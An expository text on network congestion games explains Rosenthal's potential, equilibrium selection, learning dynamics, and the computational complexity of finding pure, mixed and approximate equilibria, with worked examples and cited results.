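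The same procedure recovers the potential from the players' costs, without the link tables. In the six-link example, start with both players leaving by link 1 and call the potential there 0. If only player 1 switches to link 2, their cost falls by 3, so the potential is −3. If only player 2 switches, their cost falls by 2, so the potential is −2. If player 2 follows player 1 to link 2, player 2's cost rises by 4, so the potential is −3 + 4 = 1. Adding 5 to the four numbers gives the values in the table above. Rosenthal's sum, which starts at a load of 0, gives values one higher than those in the table if link 6 also has a cost of 1 at a load of 0.

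It follows that only differences in the potential are meaningful, not its level. If one network has a potential of 18 and another has 12, a planner cannot conclude from these values which network is better.

Uniqueness also depends on the potential being exact. Fabrikant and colleagues point out that a function can be used to search for an equilibrium as long as it always changes in the same direction as the mover's payoff, even if the amounts differ. Many functions meet this condition, including twice the Rosenthal potential and its cube.

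### Does the potential measure anything?

Every improvement step lowers the potential, but Fabrikant and colleagues write that the function has no intuitive interpretation as social welfare (how well the players are doing as a group) or anything like it. In their words, "it just accurately absorbs progress".

The potential does not measure welfare, because it can fall while total travel time rises. For example, two drivers can each take a main road or a back road. The main road takes 10 minutes if one driver uses it and 14 minutes each if both do, while the back road always takes 15. At first the drivers take different roads, so total travel time and the potential are both 25 minutes. Then the driver on the back road moves to the main road, which saves that driver one minute but adds four to the other's trip. Total travel time rises to 28 minutes, but the potential falls to 10 + 14 = 24.

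In *Potential Games*, Monderer and Shapley looked at a model of competing firms and asked what the firms were jointly trying to maximise if a single function captured all their incentives. They had no answer, but they thought the existence of such a function was useful for analysing the game.

The potential can be interpreted as a cost that all players share, though not as a measure of welfare. The formula C_i(s) = Φ(s) − Φ(s without player i) expresses each player's cost as Φ(s), which is the same for everyone, minus a term that the player's own choice of path cannot affect. In the six-link example, player 1's cost is always 1 less than the potential when player 2 takes {1,5}, and always 2 less when player 2 takes {2,6}. If every player's cost were Φ(s) instead, they would therefore have exactly the same reasons to switch or stay. Players who care only about their own travel time behave,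 one move at a time, like a team trying to minimize Φ, although none of them has that goal and reaching it may not be good for them.

Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, gives a related description of potentials in general. He splits a game with p players into 2^p component games played simultaneously. In each component, only the choices of certain "active" players affect the payoffs. Sandholm proves that the original game has a potential if and only if the active players in each component have identical payoff functions. The potential is then the sum of these shared payoffs.

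With two players on a network, this kind of split is easy to find by hand. Each player's cost is what their path would cost if they were alone, plus a surcharge of c_e(2) − c_e(1) on every link that both players use. The cost of travelling alone depends only on that player's choice, while the surcharge depends on both choices and is the same for both players. Adding the two players' costs of travelling alone and counting the surcharge once gives the Rosenthal potential. When both players in the six-link example leave by link 1, each has a cost of 1 for travelling alone and the surcharge is 3, so the potential is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The total cost is 8 because it includes the surcharge once for each player.

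## Reading the equilibria off the potential

When one player switches paths, the potential Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's cost, so a profile is a pure Nash equilibrium if and only if no player can lower Φ by switching alone. A profile with the lowest Φ always meets this condition, so a pure equilibrium exists, but other profiles may meet it too.

The three-player network of Fabrikant and colleagues shows how this works. It has 27 profiles, but the potential depends only on how many players take each path, so ten values cover them all:

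| Players on S–X–T | Players on S–Y–T | Players on S–X–Y–T | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 29 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 33 |

In every row except the first, some player can lower Φ by switching paths. The game therefore has three pure equilibria, which differ only in who takes S–Y–T. That player has a cost of 5, and the other two each have a cost of 6.

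### Why improvement steps come to an end

Suppose the players start with one on each path, where Φ = 18, and switch paths one at a time whenever doing so lowers their own cost. If A moves to S–X–T first, Φ falls to 15 and the game is in equilibrium. If C moves there first, Φ falls only to 17, and A can then save 2 by moving to S–Y–T, which brings Φ to 15. The two sequences end in different equilibria, with C on S–Y–T in the first and A on it in the second.

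Any such sequence must end, because each improvement step lowers Φ, so the players can never return to an earlier profile, and there are only finitely many profiles. It can stop only when no player can improve, which is an equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley named this the finite improvement property. It holds regardless of which player moves at each step, and the mover doesn't have to pick the best available path, although the sequence can be very long. Matching pennies lacks the property because the players' improvements cycle through the four cells forever.

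The players don't need to know the potential, or even each other's costs. A player considering a move only has to compare their current cost with the cost of another path, given the other players' current choices.

### The three equilibria of the six-link example

Rosenthal's six-link example has two pure equilibria, one with costs (1, 1) at Φ = 2 and the other with costs (1, 2) at Φ = 3. The second does not minimise the potential, but any switch by one player raises Φ to 5 or 6, so two players who start there will stay.

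The game also has a mixed equilibrium. To find it, let player 1 leave A by link 1 with probability p, and let player 2 do so with probability q. Player 1's expected cost is

If the other player takes link 1 with probability q, a player's expected cost is 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q on link 1 and q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q on link 2.

Player 1 is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so q = 1/2. Player 2's expected cost is

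If the other player takes link 1 with probability p, a player's expected cost is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p by link 1 and 2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3p by link 2.

These are equal when p = 2/3. Player 1 therefore uses link 1 with probability 2/3 and link 2 with probability 1/3, and player 2 uses each link with probability 1/2. The expected costs are 2.5 for player 1 and 3 for player 2, so both players do worse than in either pure equilibrium.

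The mixed equilibrium is also unstable. If player 1 used link 1 with probability 0.7 instead of 2/3, player 2's expected cost would be 3.1 by link 1 and 2.9 by link 2. Player 2 would then prefer link 2, which would give player 1 more reason to use link 1, and the two would move to the pure equilibrium with costs (1, 2). The expected potential is 4 in the mixed equilibrium, higher than in either pure equilibrium.

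### When players switch at the same time

The finite improvement property depends on players moving one at a time. On the two identical roads from earlier, a driver needs 10 minutes alone and 20 minutes when sharing the road. Suppose both drivers start on the left road. Each sees that the right road is empty and would take 10 minutes, so both switch, and both again need 20 minutes. The next day both switch back, and this can continue forever. Either move alone would have lowered the potential from 30 to 20, but the two moves together leave it at 30.

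Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, studied how common such cycles are. They drew the potential of each profile at random and let all players repeatedly choose their best response to the previous round. They proved that with two players and enough actions, play almost always ends up alternating between two profiles. Their bound implies that this happens within 16 rounds with a probability of 99%.

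The potential explains why two players can't get into a cycle longer than two days, as long as there are no ties. On Tuesday player 2 responds to player 1's Monday choice, and on Wednesday player 1 responds to player 2's Tuesday choice. This chain of replies is a sequence of one-at-a-time improvements, so it settles on an equilibrium. A second chain starts with player 2's Monday choice and settles in the same way. If both chains reach the same equilibrium, the players stay there. If they reach different ones, the players alternate forever between two profiles, each pairing player 1's choice from one equilibrium with player 2's choice from the other. In the two-road example, one chain settles on "player 1 left, player 2 right" and the other on the reverse, so both drivers are on the same road every day.

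Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found in simulations that play among three or more players nearly always reaches an equilibrium once the players have many actions. This result does not apply directly to traffic, because they drew each profile's potential independently, whereas profiles in a congestion game share links and so have related potentials. For example, three drivers choosing between two identical roads will still switch back and forth together if they all start on the same one.

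Adding inertia solves the problem on the two roads. If each driver who wants to switch does so only with probability one half, they reach an equilibrium after two days on average, because each day until then there is a one-half chance that exactly one of them moves.

### When players switch as a group

Players at a Nash equilibrium may also be able to lower their costs by agreeing to switch links together. Holzman and Monderer (2014), in *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games*, give an example with two players and two links, a and b. Link a costs 0 for one user and 2 each for two. Link b costs 3 for one user and 1 each for two.

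| | Player 2 takes a | Player 2 takes b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes a | 2, 2 (Φ = 2) | 0, 3 (Φ = 3) |
| Player 1 takes b | 3, 0 (Φ = 3) | 1, 1 (Φ = 4) |

Link a has the lower cost whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to take it, at a cost of 2 each. If both moved to link b, each would have a cost of 1, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The joint move halves both players' costs but raises the potential from 2 to 4, because the change in potential is the sum of each player's own cost change when they move one at a time. The first player to leave link a would raise their own cost by 1, and so would the second.

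*Strong Equilibrium in Cost Sharing Connection Games* (Epstein, Feldman and Mansour, 2007) defines a strong equilibrium as a profile from which no group of players can switch so that every member gains. Rosenthal's theorem does not guarantee that one exists, and the game in the table has none.

The example relies on a link whose cost falls with use, which is unusual for a road. Holzman and Monderer proved that if costs never fall with use, every pure Nash equilibrium is strong on extension-parallel networks. An extension-parallel network is a single link, two smaller extension-parallel networks placed side by side, or a smaller one with a single link added before or after it. Two towns joined by several separate roads form such a network. On any other network, some nondecreasing costs leave the game without a strong equilibrium.

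The network with points S, X, Y and T is outside the class because of its cross-link from X to Y. Suppose two drivers travel from S to T. S–X and Y–T each take 10 minutes with one driver and 20 with two, S–Y and X–T always take 25, and X–Y takes no time. If both drivers take S–X–Y–T, each needs 40 minutes, and a driver who switched alone would need 45. If one took S–X–T and the other S–Y–T, each would need only 35, but this split is not an equilibrium because either driver could cut their own trip to 30 minutes by switching to S–X–Y–T.

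Ruling out group deviations with a potential requires a stronger kind of function. *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property* (2009) credits Ron Holzman and Nissan Law-Yone with the idea of a strong potential function, which decreases whenever a group makes a switch that benefits all its members. Both examples show that the Rosenthal potential is not generally a strong potential.

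Both pure equilibria of the six-link example are strong. The players could jointly move from costs (1, 2) to (1, 1), but player 1 would gain nothing, and the definition requires everyone in the group to gain. In practice, player 2 might well persuade player 1 to move with a small favour.

### Does the lowest potential predict where players end up?

When a game has several equilibria, we can choose among them by picking the one with the lowest potential. In the six-link example, this selects the equilibrium with costs (1, 1). The choice doesn't depend on which exact potential we use, since any two differ by a constant. It can leave a tie, as in the three-player network, where all three equilibria have the same potential. We also need a reason to expect players to reach the minimum, since none of them is trying to minimise the potential.

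Monderer and Shapley noticed that the potential's minimiser matched some well-known laboratory results, but they declined to explain why. (They worked with payoffs rather than costs, so they maximised their potential.) John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran the experiments, which Crawford (1991) describes in detail in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. In the main treatment, groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7. A student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Every outcome in which all the students chose the same effort was an equilibrium.

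If we treat payoffs as negative costs, this game has the exact potential

Φ = 0.10 × (sum of all efforts) − 0.20 × (lowest effort).

When n players all choose effort e, the potential equals (0.10n − 0.20)·e. In a large group, it is lowest at e = 1, the worst equilibrium for everybody. In another treatment, effort was free, which removes the 0.10n term and puts the minimum at e = 7. With two players, the potential is zero at all seven equilibria, so it cannot be used to choose among them.

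| Treatment | Effort with the lowest Φ | What the students did |
|---|---|---|
| Large group, costly effort | 1 | 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
| Large group, free effort | 7 | 96% reached effort 7 by the fifth round |
| Pairs, new partner each round | All tie | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner throughout | All tie | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |

The match in the large groups is impressive, particularly because John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's rival theory of equilibrium selection did badly there. Their theory gives priority to an equilibrium that is better for everyone, so it predicted an effort of 7 in the first treatment too.

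But the results don't show that the potential determined players' choices. Crawford explains them by how people adapt to what they have seen others do. In his simplified version, effort 1 always earns 1, while effort 2 earns 2 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise. If players meet in random pairs, effort 2 earns more on average as long as fewer than half of the population choose effort 1. If the whole population plays together, one person choosing effort 1 is enough to make effort 2 worse for everyone else. Large groups therefore end up at the lowest effort, even though nobody is trying to minimise the potential.

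Other experiments by the same team are harder to explain by any fixed rule for selecting an equilibrium. When payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum, each group settled on the equilibrium that matched its first-round median. That median varied between groups, so nobody could have predicted the outcome from the payoffs alone.

### Players who sometimes choose a worse path

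Noise in the players' choices gives a more direct reason to expect the potential minimiser. Suppose that at each moment one randomly chosen player reconsiders, and picks each path with a probability proportional to

exp(−cost of that path / T).

Here T measures the noise. When T is close to zero, the player almost always takes the lowest-cost path, and when T is very large, the player chooses almost at random. Game theorists call this log-linear learning or the logit rule. *Optimal Teaming for Coordination with Bounded Rationality via Convex Optimization* (2025) interprets the corresponding parameter as a measure of the players' rationality.

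In the long run, the players spend a share of time at each profile s proportional to exp(−Φ(s)/T). We can check this with two profiles that differ only in one player's path. When that player reconsiders, the odds of choosing one path over the other depend only on the difference in the player's own cost, which equals the difference in Φ. With these shares, the player therefore moves between the two profiles equally often in each direction, so the shares don't change. This is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, and the lecture *Thermodynamical behaviour in evolutionary games* uses it to apply the laws of thermodynamics to such games.

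In the six-link example with noise T = 1, the players spend about 70% of the time at the equilibrium with Φ = 2 and 26% at the one with Φ = 3. With T = 0.2, they spend over 99% of the time at the equilibrium with Φ = 2. As T approaches zero, the share of time they spend at the minimum of Φ approaches 100%.

The long run may take a very long time to arrive. The players leave the equilibrium with Φ = 3 only if one of them accepts a worse path, and the easiest way is for player 2 to accept a cost of 4 instead of 2. With T = 0.2, player 2 does this about once in 22,000 revisions, and half the time switches back afterwards. If one player reconsiders each day, the pair will need about 240 years on average to reach the better equilibrium. Low noise makes the long-run prediction more precise but also delays it, so the starting point would matter more for most commuters.

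Lawrence Blume, an economist, studied noisy revision in large populations where each player interacts with only a few neighbours. He then showed, in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (1993), that such populations can settle on one equilibrium even if nobody ever chooses a worse option. In simple coordination games with two strategies, revising in a random order is enough for players to settle on the risk-dominant strategy, which is the better one against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. The potential favours the same strategy in these games.

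### Equilibria that survive small mistakes

An older approach, due to Selten, discards equilibria that depend on nobody ever making a mistake. Suppose two travellers can each take a ferry or a road. The ferry costs 10 for one passenger and 5 each for two, and the road always costs 10. If both take the road, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if there is any chance that the other traveller will board the ferry by mistake, the ferry is cheaper on average, so only the equilibrium with both on the ferry survives.

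Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibria are the limits of equilibria in games where players must play every strategy with at least some small probability, as that probability shrinks to zero. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean proved in 2014 that every finite potential game has a pure equilibrium of this kind, and Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) confirm the result in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*.

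The potential can be used to show that at least one pure equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect. Suppose each player chooses an intended path but takes each other path by mistake with a small probability ε. If a player changes their intended path, the expected potential and that player's expected cost change by the same amount, so a profile of intended paths with the lowest expected potential is an equilibrium of the game with mistakes. There are only finitely many profiles, so at least one has the lowest expected potential for arbitrarily small ε, and that profile is trembling-hand perfect.

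Recognising a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium can be much harder than knowing that one exists. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to check whether a given pure profile qualifies, even with three players who all have the same payoffs. Checking for an ordinary pure equilibrium only requires comparing each player's cost with the cost of their alternatives.

Trembles also narrow down the equilibria less than one might hope. In the six-link example, a player who switched from either pure equilibrium would lose at least 2, so a small enough chance of mistakes doesn't change what anyone prefers. The mixed equilibrium also survives, because it already gives every path a positive probability. In the effort experiments with costly effort, all seven equilibria survive, including the one at effort 7, which the large groups never reached.

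## Computing an equilibrium

Rosenthal's theorem guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists, but a modeller with a large network still has to find one. Three procedures are available:

| Procedure | Suitable games | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated best responses | Any network congestion game without negative costs | Some pure equilibrium |
| Minimum-cost flow | Common-endpoint games with nondecreasing costs | A potential minimiser |
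| Rosenthal's 0–1 programme | Any network congestion game | A potential minimiser |

Repeated best responses are the easiest method to program. If all players share an origin and a destination and link costs never fall with use, minimum-cost flow is better because it is always reasonably fast. For other games, the 0–1 programme is useful when best responses take too long or the modeller wants the lowest potential. None of the three methods minimises total cost, which is a separate and generally NP-hard problem.

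### Repeated best responses

A player's best response is the path that costs them least, given what everyone else is doing. A large network has far too many paths to list, but a shortest-path search can find the cheapest one without listing them. The search needs one price for each link. A link the player already uses has the price c_e(x_e), because the load x_e already includes that player. Any other link has the price c_e(x_e + 1). The procedure is then:

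1. Start from any path choice profile.
2. Pick a player, price the links for that player, and find the cheapest path.
3. If this path costs strictly less than the player's current one, switch the player to it and update the loads.
4. Stop when every player in turn has had a chance to switch and nobody has.

The finite improvement property ensures that this procedure ends. The word "strictly" in step 3 is necessary because players who switched between equally good paths might go on forever. If no link cost is negative, Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard search method, does step 2 quickly. If some are negative, a loop can have a negative total cost, and finding the cheapest path that visits no point twice is then NP-hard in general.

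Using c_e(x_e + 1) for every link gives the wrong cost for links the driver already uses, because x_e already counts that driver. For example, if a driver is alone on a road that costs 10 for one user and 20 each for two, this error makes the road appear to cost 20. The driver would then switch to a road that costs 15, which raises the driver's cost by 5.

In the three-player network of Fabrikant and colleagues, let A again start on S–X–Y–T, B on S–X–T and C on S–Y–T. If C moves first and A second, they face these prices:

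| Link | Price for C at the start | Price for A after C's move |
|---|---|---|
| S to X | 5 | 5 |
| S to Y | 4 | 4 |
| X to Y | 2 | 1 |
| X to T | 3 | 6 |
| Y to T | 5 | 1 |

C's cost would be 8 on S–X–T, 9 on S–Y–T and 12 on S–X–Y–T, so C switches to S–X–T. A's cost is now 7 on S–X–Y–T and would be 11 on S–X–T or 5 on S–Y–T, so A switches to S–Y–T. These moves lower the potential from 18 to 17 and then to 15, and the resulting routes form one of the three equilibria found earlier. The procedure checks every player once more and stops because no player can lower their cost by switching.

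### Minimum-cost flow

For games in which all players share an origin and a destination, Fabrikant and colleagues' flow method uses the n one-player copies of each link described earlier. If costs are nondecreasing, x players on a link fill its first x copies, whose total cost equals the link's contribution to the Rosenthal potential. A minimum-cost flow of all n players therefore minimises the potential.

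One simple flow algorithm sends the players one at a time, each by the cheapest route still available. It also lets a later player cancel an earlier player's use of a link and recover the cost. In the three-player network, it could run as follows:

- The first player has two cheapest routes, S–X–T and S–X–Y–T, which both cost 4. Say the algorithm picks S–X–Y–T.
- The second player takes S–X–T, at a cost of 3 + 2 = 5.
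- The third player would pay at least 8 on any ordinary route. It is cheaper to go from S to Y for 4, cancel the first player's trip from X to Y, which recovers 1, and pay 3 for a second place on the link from X to T. This adds up to 6.

After the cancellation, the first player goes straight from X to T, and the third player takes over the link from Y to T. Two players now use S–X–T and one uses S–Y–T, for a total of 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. The best responses reached the same equilibrium pattern, and the flow method confirms that no profile has a lower potential. The method doesn't determine which player takes which path, but any assignment works because all the players have the same endpoints.

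The number of copies is only n times the number of links, and minimum-cost flow algorithms can run in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, in common-endpoint games, polynomial time is also enough to find a pure equilibrium that is trembling-hand perfect, meaning that it survives small mistakes by the players.

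The method fails when players have different origins and destinations, because a flow doesn't identify which player uses each link. With two such players, Ann and Ben, the minimum-cost flow might connect Ann's origin to Ben's destination.

### Rosenthal's 0–1 programme

Rosenthal's own formulation avoids this problem because its 0–1 variables, x_ie, record which player i uses which link e. The potential is not a linear function of these variables, but another set of 0–1 variables, y_ej, with one for each entry in the cost tables, makes it linear:

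minimise the sum of c_e(j)·y_ej over all links e and loads j,

subject to conservation of flow for each player, and y_e1 + ... + y_en = x_1e + ... + x_ne for each link.

When costs are nondecreasing, the minimum uses y_e1 before y_e2 and so on, so each link contributes the right amount. If costs can fall with use, the modeller must enforce this order with the constraint y_e(j+1) ≤ y_ej. The three-player network has 15 variables of each kind, and the minimum value is again 15.

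Players with the same endpoints are interchangeable, so the modeller can replace their separate x variables with one whole number per link. In the earlier example with 100 vehicles and six links, the vehicles form two groups, so 12 whole numbers replace 600 binary variables.

Integer programming software can often find the lowest potential, but no known method is fast for every game. To see why, suppose a link costs 0 when one player uses it and 1 per player when two or more do. The lowest potential is then 0 exactly when all the players can travel without sharing a link, and deciding whether they can is a classic NP-complete problem.

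An equilibrium doesn't have to minimise the potential, so the modeller doesn't have to solve the programme to optimality. If the software runs out of time, the modeller can take the best profile it has found and continue with best responses, which lower the potential further until they reach an equilibrium.

### Why differing endpoints make the problem hard

When the players have different endpoints, no known method is guaranteed to find a pure equilibrium quickly. The reason to doubt that such a method exists comes from a class of problems called PLS, for "polynomial local search". In a PLS problem, the goal is to find a solution with no better neighbour, and there must be fast procedures for three tasks: producing a starting solution, computing the cost of any solution, and either finding a better neighbouring solution or confirming that there is none.

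Finding an equilibrium of a network congestion game is a local search problem. The solutions are path choice profiles, the cost is the potential, and two profiles are neighbours if they differ in one player's path. Each step is fast, but the definition of a local search problem does not limit the number of steps.

Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete when players have different endpoints, which means that every problem in PLS can be translated into this one. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore also solve a well-known local search version of the travelling salesman problem. The result does not make the problem NP-hard. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues explain in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) that a problem that always has an easily checked solution cannot be NP-hard unless the classes NP and co-NP are the same, and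 most researchers believe they are different.

The original proof for networks is extremely complicated. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006) found a simpler one in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, which starts from the max-cut problem. In the local search version, the task is to split the nodes of a graph with weighted edges into two groups so that moving any single node to the other group would not increase the total weight of the edges between the groups. This problem was already known to be PLS-complete.

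Ackermann and colleagues turn every point of the graph into a player who can stay out or go in. Staying out costs half the total weight of the point's edges. Going in means using one resource for each of those edges, shared with the player at the other end. A resource costs nothing if it has one user, and costs each user the weight of the edge if it has two. The cost of going in is therefore the total weight of the player's edges to others who are in. This is lower than the cost of staying out exactly when more than half of the player's edge weight leads to players who are out, which is also when the cut is heavier with the point in the "in" group. The equilibria are therefore the local optima of the max-cut problem, the cuts that moving a single point cannot improve.

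To turn this game into a routing problem, Ackermann and colleagues draw a grid with one row and one column for each player. Links lead only right or down. Player i enters at the left end of row i and leaves at the bottom of column i, or takes a private link, which represents staying out. Links to the right cost more in lower rows, by enough to outweigh all the shared costs, so player i's best route through the grid follows row i to column i and then goes straight down. Any two of these routes cross at exactly one point, where the cost the two players share is placed. Each player needs a separate origin and destination, since otherwise players could choose which row to enter.

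Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi (2020) report in *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* that Ackermann and colleagues also proved PLS-completeness for networks with linear costs, so restricting costs to linear functions doesn't remove the difficulty. Bilò and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a pure equilibrium when costs are nondecreasing and each player uses at most two resources at once.

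### How long players can take to get there

Fabrikant and colleagues also proved that some games have starting profiles from which every sequence of improvement steps to an equilibrium is exponentially long. This result covers only improvement steps, whereas PLS-completeness concerns any algorithm, but unlike the hardness implied by PLS-completeness, it doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. They also showed that finding an equilibrium the players could reach from a given start is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

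Ackermann and colleagues proved that best responses can also take exponentially many steps in common-endpoint games, even though the flow method solves these games quickly. They take a game with differing endpoints and a starting profile from which players take exponentially many best responses. They then add a common origin with a link to each old origin, and a common destination with a link from each old destination. Each new link has zero cost for one user but a prohibitively high cost for two. If the players start on separate new links, none of them ever gains by sharing one, so they all keep their old endpoints and still take exponentially many best responses.

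The flow method quickly finds an equilibrium of the enlarged game, but it may send a player from one traveller's origin in the original game to another's destination, so it does not solve the original game. The example also shows that computing an equilibrium quickly is no evidence that commuters would reach one quickly.

Best responses always reach an equilibrium reasonably fast if each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid. All of a player's strategies then have the same size, called the matroid's rank. If X and Y are two of these strategies, the player can replace any one resource in X that is not in Y with some resource from Y and still have a valid strategy. The simplest example is choosing one of several parallel roads, where the rank is 1. Another example is a journey through a fixed series of towns with several roads between each town and the next, where the rank is the number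 of stages.

Ackermann and colleagues proved that with n players and m resources, such a game reaches an equilibrium after at most

n² · m · rank

best responses, where the rank is the largest of any player's. For 100 drivers on a journey of three stages with four roads each, the limit is 100² × 12 × 3 = 360,000. This is a worst case, and a computer can easily handle it.

The proof computes Rosenthal's potential from each cost's position in a sorted list instead of from the cost itself. The list contains all n·m entries of the cost tables in increasing order, with equal costs sharing a position. In a matroid game, a best response amounts to a set of one-for-one exchanges, none of which replaces a resource with a more expensive one. Every best response that lowers the player's true cost therefore also lowers the sum of the positions of that player's costs, and so lowers the potential. This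 potential is a whole number, so it falls by at least 1 each time. It is the sum of at most n · rank terms, none larger than n·m, which gives the limit on the number of steps. The argument does not need costs to be nondecreasing.

Paths in a network usually don't form a matroid. In the three-player network, a player on S–X–T who wants to take S–Y–T has to replace both links at once, because replacing only one doesn't leave a path. Ackermann and colleagues showed that the matroid property is essentially the only condition on individual players' strategies that rules out long sequences. They can build a game that works like a binary counter out of players who each have to weigh one resource against two others. Groups of players act as the digits, and a sequence of best responses takes them through every number in turn, more than a billion with 30 groups.

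### Does allowing randomisation help?

A pure equilibrium is a special case of a mixed one, so finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, is no harder than finding a pure one and could be easier. The relevant complexity classes for this problem are PPAD and CLS.

PPAD contains problems that resemble finding a Brouwer fixed point, whose existence Nash used to prove that equilibria exist. Its defining problem involves an enormous network in which each point has at most one link in and one link out. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the other end of that path or an end of any other. Such an end must exist, but following the path could take exponentially long. Finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete for general games.

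We can look for an equilibrium of a congestion game either as a fixed point or by local search on the potential, so the problem belongs to both PPAD and PLS. Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class CLS, for "continuous local search", in 2011 to classify such problems. Fearnley and colleagues later proved that CLS contains exactly the problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS. They also showed that these are the problems that can be solved by gradient descent on a bounded region, which repeatedly takes a small step downhill until it can make no further progress. Since researchers believe that neither PPAD nor PLS contains the other, a CLS-complete problem is probably easier than a PLS-complete one, though still hard.

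Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding an equilibrium in general congestion games is CLS-complete when mixed equilibria are allowed. Their proof relies on interactions among five players at a time, and the players' strategies don't have to be paths, so equilibria in road networks could still have been easier to find.

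In September 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is CLS-complete even if every link has a linear cost a·k and the network contains no loops. They start from the problem of finding a point where gradient descent would stop on a quadratic function, already known to be CLS-complete. The expected potential of a game cannot contain the square of a player's own probability, so they represent each variable by two copies, x and y, and replace x² with x·y. Extra terms push the copies towards each other.

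But potentials of this kind always have a minimum at which nobody randomises, while the solution to the quadratic problem may lie at an intermediate value. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore designed the game to give the solution in either case. If certain players randomise, the solution appears directly in the probabilities. If none of them does, their choices solve a discrete local search problem, from which the quadratic problem's solution follows. Finally, they placed the game on an adapted version of Ackermann and colleagues' grid.

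A fast method for finding mixed equilibria in these networks would therefore solve every problem in CLS. There are several reasons to think this is impossible. Fearnley and colleagues showed that a fast method for CLS would let us take any PPAD-complete problem and any PLS-complete problem and solve at least one of them. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists many cryptographic assumptions that would each make even a subclass of CLS hard.

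More recently, *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) proved that CLS is hard on average in an idealised setting where everyone can look up the values of a shared random function. The result needs no unproved assumption, but it is not known whether standard cryptographic assumptions can replace the random function. All of this evidence concerns specially constructed problems, and translating them into road networks gives networks that look nothing like typical ones.

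### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

A commuter may not bother to change route to save a few seconds, so it may be enough to find a ρ-approximate equilibrium, in which no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of ρ. With ρ = 1.05, no player can save more than about 5%.

Chien and Sinclair (2007), in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, proved that players get there quickly if they all have the same strategies and no link's cost jumps too sharply. To be precise, one extra user must never multiply a link's cost by more than a factor α. If players move only when they can save more than a fraction ε of their cost, and the player with the largest relative saving always goes first, they need at most about

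n · α · ln(nC) / ε

moves, where C is the highest cost any player can have. Affine costs satisfy the condition with α = 2. With 100 players, a highest cost of 1,000 and a tolerance of 5%, the limit is about 46,000 moves.

The proof depends on each move lowering the potential Φ by at least a fraction ε/(αn). When costs are nondecreasing, the potential is at most the total cost, so the player with the highest cost has a cost of at least Φ/n. If that player moves, the potential falls by at least εΦ/n. If another player moves, the player with the highest cost could have taken the same new path at a cost of at most α times the mover's new cost. But the mover had the larger relative saving, so the mover's old cost was at least 1/α of the highest cost, and the potential falls by at least εΦ/(αn).

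Chien and Sinclair proved a similar limit for players who move in any order, as long as each player regularly gets a chance to move. They also let players have different tolerances, and found that players who move for small gains cannot force those who wait for larger gains to move often.

However, the argument requires players to copy each other's paths, which they can't always do if their endpoints differ. Skopalik and Vöcking (2008), in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, constructed games in which players with different strategies need exponentially many moves to reach an approximate equilibrium, even though no cost jumps sharply. They also proved that finding a ρ-approximate equilibrium of a general congestion game is PLS-complete for any polynomial-time computable factor ρ. *PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* (2025) contains a new proof of this kind of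 result.

There is a fast method for finding an approximate local minimum of any PLS problem, including the Rosenthal potential, but some players may still be far from their best response at such a minimum. For example, if the potential is 10,000, a player who cuts their cost from 2 to 1 halves their own cost but lowers the potential by only 0.01%.

Better results are possible if the costs are polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, found a polynomial-time algorithm that works for players with different strategies. For affine costs, its factor is as close to 2 as one likes. The algorithm works as follows:

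1. Work out what each player's best path would cost if nobody else were travelling, and start everyone on that path.
2. Divide the players into blocks according to this cost, with the highest costs in the first block.
3. Go through the blocks in order. Players in the current block may move only if this cuts their cost by a factor slightly above 2. Players in the next block may move for almost any improvement.
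4. When nobody in these two blocks can make such a move, fix the current block's paths for good and go on to the next block.

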